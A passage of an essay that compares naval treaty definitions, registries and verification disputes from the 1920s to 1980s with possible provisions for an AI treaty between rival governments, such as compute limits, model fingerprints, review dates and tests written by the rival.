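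The yardstick was still useful politically, because it gave both governments a reason to reopen the talks. MacDonald also agreed that the two navies should be equal, which Britain had refused to accept at Geneva. Stimson later recalled that Jones had called the formula camouflage. Jones told the American delegation that the formula was meant only for particular building programmes at a particular time.

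### Different totals for different ships

The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in April 1930, used separate limits instead of the formula. It divided cruisers by whether they carried a gun larger than 6.1 inches.

| Limit for the end of 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with larger guns, number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
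| Cruisers with larger guns, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Cruisers with smaller guns, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| All cruisers, tons | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |
| Submarines, tons | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The United States got more large cruisers, and Britain got more small ones. Both countries made real cuts. The Americans gave up five of their 23 large cruisers, and the First Lord of the Admiralty listed three 8-inch cruisers that Britain would no longer build (Hansard, 1930).

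Something like the yardstick survived in one article, which let the United States exchange each of its last three large cruisers for 15,166 tons of smaller ones. Jones's gun factor valued a new 10,000-ton cruiser at only about 10,400 tons of new smaller ships. But if the United States exchanged all three, its cruisers would total 338,998 tons, two tons less than Britain's. The negotiators seem to have chosen the rate to make the totals equal, without trying to measure what an 8-inch gun was worth.

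Designers soon exploited the split. Japan built four *Mogami*-class cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, and after the treaty expired it rearmed each with ten 8-inch guns. The United States built cruisers of about 10,000 tons with fifteen 6-inch guns. Britain had wanted the class for small patrol ships, but it came to include some of the largest cruisers afloat.

An AI treaty could similarly set separate limits on computation for training models and for running them. In this invented example, each country cuts its plans by 20%.

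| | Country A, plan | Country A, limit | Country B, plan | Country B, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 200 | 160 | 50 | 40 |
| Running models | 100 | 80 | 150 | 120 |

The cuts are proportional, and neither country has to switch to the other's way of developing AI. But B's government would have to defend a treaty that lets A use four times as much computation for training. A developer could also declare work in the wrong category. For example, if a model writes practice problems for its successor, the computation looks like ordinary use but is for training.

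### Why Japan left

Japan's 12 large cruisers had 60% of the tonnage that the treaty allowed the United States, but its navy had wanted 70%. In private talks, the American senator David Reed and the Japanese delegate Tsuneo Matsudaira worked out a compromise under which the United States would not complete its sixteenth large cruiser before 1936, its seventeenth before 1937 or its eighteenth before 1938. The treaty's limits expired at the end of 1936, so while they applied, Japan would have 72% of the American tonnage when the United States had 15 of these ships and 68% when it had 16.

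The American government could therefore point to 60% and the Japanese government to about 70%. Braisted reports that William Pratt, the chief American naval adviser, accepted the arrangement because he didn't expect Congress to pay for the full number by 1936. But the delay only postponed the disagreement.

Many Japanese naval officers condemned the London Treaty. Japan had completed more cruisers than the United States, and the treaty forced it to slow its building programme, which gave the Americans a chance to catch up. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had pushed the treaty through. Hamaguchi died the following year. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington Treaty. It wanted a "common upper limit", the same total tonnage for every major navy, and in January 1936 it walked out of the conference held to negotiate a replacement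 for the London Treaty.

An equal total would also have been one-sided, because Britain and the United States had to divide their fleets between oceans while Japan could keep its fleet in the western Pacific. Better definitions probably wouldn't have kept Japan in the system, since it had already seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and its navy objected to the ratio itself. But stating unequal totals openly is politically risky, because opponents can easily turn them into a grievance.

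### Visible differences and shared figures

Governments can also keep a definition but make its exceptions easier to check. For example, *SALT II* required the Soviet tankers to have visible differences that were "functionally related", meaning that they showed the plane couldn't do a heavy bomber's job, so new paint wasn't enough.

The treaty set a lower standard for heavy bombers already in service. To avoid being counted as a carrier of long-range cruise missiles, such a bomber only had to look different from those that carried them. The United States gave its missile-carrying B-52s curved fairings where the wings met the body, which made the planes identifiable by satellite but did not help them carry missiles.

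Data centres could roughly meet the stricter standard. A treaty might exempt a site from training limits if its chips lacked the fast links needed to train a large model together, and inspectors could check the cables and switches. But the owner would have to buy less flexible equipment, and might secretly add faster links later. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips with slowed links, so an exempt site's links would have to be far slower than normal. For a model, the parties could record a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from its weights. This would identify the file, as the fairing identified the bomber, but wouldn't show what the model is unable to do.

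Shared databases help with a different problem, which is that parties may measure in different units. Five years after the Washington Treaty, the British revealed at Geneva that they had measured their capital ships in an older unit. The ships came to about 604,000 standard tons, which Braisted says brought the British, American and Japanese fleets closer to 6:5:3 than to the intended 5:5:3. The London Treaty required each country to report a new warship's displacement, dimensions and largest gun within a month of laying it down, and again within a month of completing it. SALT II had an agreed database of each side's weapons, which both governments were to update regularly.

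An AI version could require developers to report every training run above a certain size within 30 days of starting it and again within 30 days of finishing. They would state the computation used, any earlier model they had built on and a digital fingerprint of the resulting model. A rival would learn from these reports how large each project was and when it might finish. If later cuts depended on registered holdings, a government would also have a reason to inflate its entries before the starting date, much as Britain may have ordered the G3 battlecruisers so that it had something to give up in negotiations.

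### Settling what the words meant

Some repairs only clarify the text. Soon after the London conference, the United States noticed that the article on replacing old ships did not specify whether the word "category" included the two classes of cruiser. It asked Japan and Britain to confirm that a country could replace a worn-out cruiser only with one of the same class. Both agreed in writing, but Britain made an exception in its reply, which was printed with the treaty. Some of its new 6-inch tonnage would replace ships with 7.5-inch guns.

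These notes were more effective than the 1972 American statement about "heavy" missiles because the other parties accepted them. A side document can also leave people outside the talks unaware of what they are approving. The US Senate consented to the London Treaty on the explicit understanding that no secret agreements changed its terms.

SALT II repaired another vague rule from 1972, the limit on enlarging missile silos. The new text allowed a 32% increase in volume, the same as making a silo 15% wider, and let each side make the silo wider, deeper or both. This was a fairly generous reading of the old rule, but it ended the argument over dimensions.

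An AI treaty could include an annex of worked examples with agreed answers. The parties might settle whether a fine-tuned copy of a published model counts as new, and whether an agent that enters a company's server but does no damage has caused an incident. Agreeing on a few dozen such cases would take time, but it would expose disagreements before the treaty took effect. A party could exploit the annex by arguing that any case not listed there is exempt.

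### A commission for new cases

The 1972 agreements led to the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met to discuss compliance. SALT II would have had the commission help define weapons. The treaty listed the existing heavy bombers and also counted future types that could do the same job at least as well, judged by criteria the commission would agree on. The commission would also have considered ambiguous cases, changes in the strategic situation and amendments.

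Because SALT II never took effect, the commission's record comes mainly from the 1972 agreements. In 1978 it clarified what it meant to test equipment "in an ABM mode", a phrase the ABM Treaty hadn't defined. But the commission could act only if both sides agreed, so it couldn't settle a dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American intelligence discovered in 1983. The United States said the radar's location violated the ABM Treaty, and Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

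An AI treaty might give a technical body 60 days to decide whether a new kind of system falls under a definition. The drafters would also have to say what happens if the body can't agree.

| Rule if the body can't agree | Who gains from a deadlock |
|---|---|
| The new system stays legal | The country that built it |
| The new system is banned until a decision | The rival |
| Neutral experts decide | The country with more influence over their selection |

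Such a body would need access to systems that both governments want to protect. Either side could also slow it down by submitting hundreds of trivial cases. If new systems stayed legal until the body ruled on them, a developer might release several models while the experts were still discussing the first.

The talks between Washington and Beijing are about a more modest step, a planned channel for reporting incidents. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need its own technical staff, working through existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. He thought how long it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The staff would handle notifications and wouldn't revise definitions, but they could gain experience that a commission would need. Liu Chong's proposal that the two countries adjust their response as AI risks change would need a body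 of this kind.

Joint testing has so far developed mainly among friendlier governments. In July 2025, public AI institutes from several countries, not including China, jointly tested AI agents to compare testing methods. Rivals would find joint testing much harder, but they would face many of the same technical questions about test settings and scoring.

It isn't obvious that specialists should have the final say. After Geneva, governments concluded that naval experts couldn't reach an agreement and should only advise, according to *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*. The politicians reached one in 1930. But Hoover's meeting with the Board showed how easily a politician could mistake the result of a formula for an agreement about what the formula measured.

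### Expiry and review dates

An expiry date limits the damage from a bad definition and makes a doubtful government more willing to sign. Under the London Treaty, the parties were to meet in 1935 to draw up a replacement, and nothing in the treaty would prejudice any party's position at that meeting. Japan could therefore sign without accepting its ratio permanently. SALT II was to expire at the end of 1985, and its Protocol even earlier. But an approaching expiry date also strengthens whichever party would be better off without limits.

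For AI, a review date could keep a compute threshold in line with better training methods, but the effect would depend on what happens if the parties can't agree on a new number. Suppose the threshold is $10^{25}$ operations and the computation needed for a given model falls by a factor of three each year. If the old threshold stays in force by default, a model that would just have reached it one year could be trained with a third of the computation the next year, and would no longer be covered.

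| Default without agreement | After two years | Who can best afford to refuse a deal |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold stays the same | It allows models that would have needed $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations at signing | A country that wants more capable models |
| The threshold falls by a factor of three each year | It is about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations | A country that depends less on large training runs |
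| The limit lapses | There is no threshold | A country with many chips ready to use |

The automatic cut best preserves the original limit, but only if a factor of three is about right, and estimates of that factor vary widely. Any review date also gives developers a reason to finish large projects just before the rules tighten.

The London Treaty also let a signatory exceed its limits if new ships built by an outside power threatened its security. The signatory first had to explain why, and the others could then make proportionate increases. This mattered most to Britain, because France and Italy had stayed out of the cruiser limits. An AI treaty between two countries might need a similar clause in case a third country's developers overtook theirs. But each government would judge for itself whether it was threatened, and it could cite an ally's laboratory as a pretext for exceeding its limits.

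### Passing both sides' specifications

Because software is easy to copy and test, governments could also apply more than one definition to it. If $S_A$ is the set of systems that meet one government's safety specification and $S_B$ is the set that meets the other's, the treaty would permit only systems in both:

$$S_{\text{permitted}} = S_A \cap S_B$$

A narrow definition of harm would then gain its proposer nothing, because the other side's broader definition would still apply. If China banned only autonomous weapons with all five features in its definition, and the United States banned every weapon that picks its own targets, any weapon covered by the American definition would be illegal for both. The two governments wouldn't have to agree on a single definition.

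This approach would also reject more safe systems. If each specification wrongly rejected 10% of them, independently of the other, together they would reject 19%. More seriously, either government could write a specification that the other's systems couldn't meet. For example, one government could require that no outsider be able to retrain a model, which would rule out every model with published weights. The other could require that foreign inspectors receive a copy of the weights, which most companies that host their own models would refuse.

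Requiring each government's models to pass its own specification wouldn't prevent this, because a hosted model would easily pass the rule against retraining. The parties could limit both specifications to harms they had agreed on and let the technical body remove requirements that excluded a whole class of systems. But excluding a whole class may sometimes be correct. If published models were too dangerous above some level of ability, removing the requirement would make the treaty less safe.

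### Tests written by the rival

Each government could also write the test questions for the other's models. It would have a stronger motive than the developer to find weaknesses, and the developer couldn't train its model on questions it hadn't seen. But the questions would reveal what the testing government knows. For example, a good test of hacking ability might use software flaws that the government had found and kept secret. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar trade-off in weapons inspections, where better monitoring also reveals more secrets.

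A hostile examiner could make the questions unreasonably hard or vague. The parties could discourage this the way people share a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. One government would write two test sets, the other would choose one for its own models, and the author's models would take the remaining set. An author who made one set unfair would risk having its own models take it. This wouldn't help if both sets exploited a weakness that only the rival's models had. For example, if only the rival had published its models' weights, and both sets let testers retrain any model with public weights, the rival would be at a disadvantage whichever set it chose.
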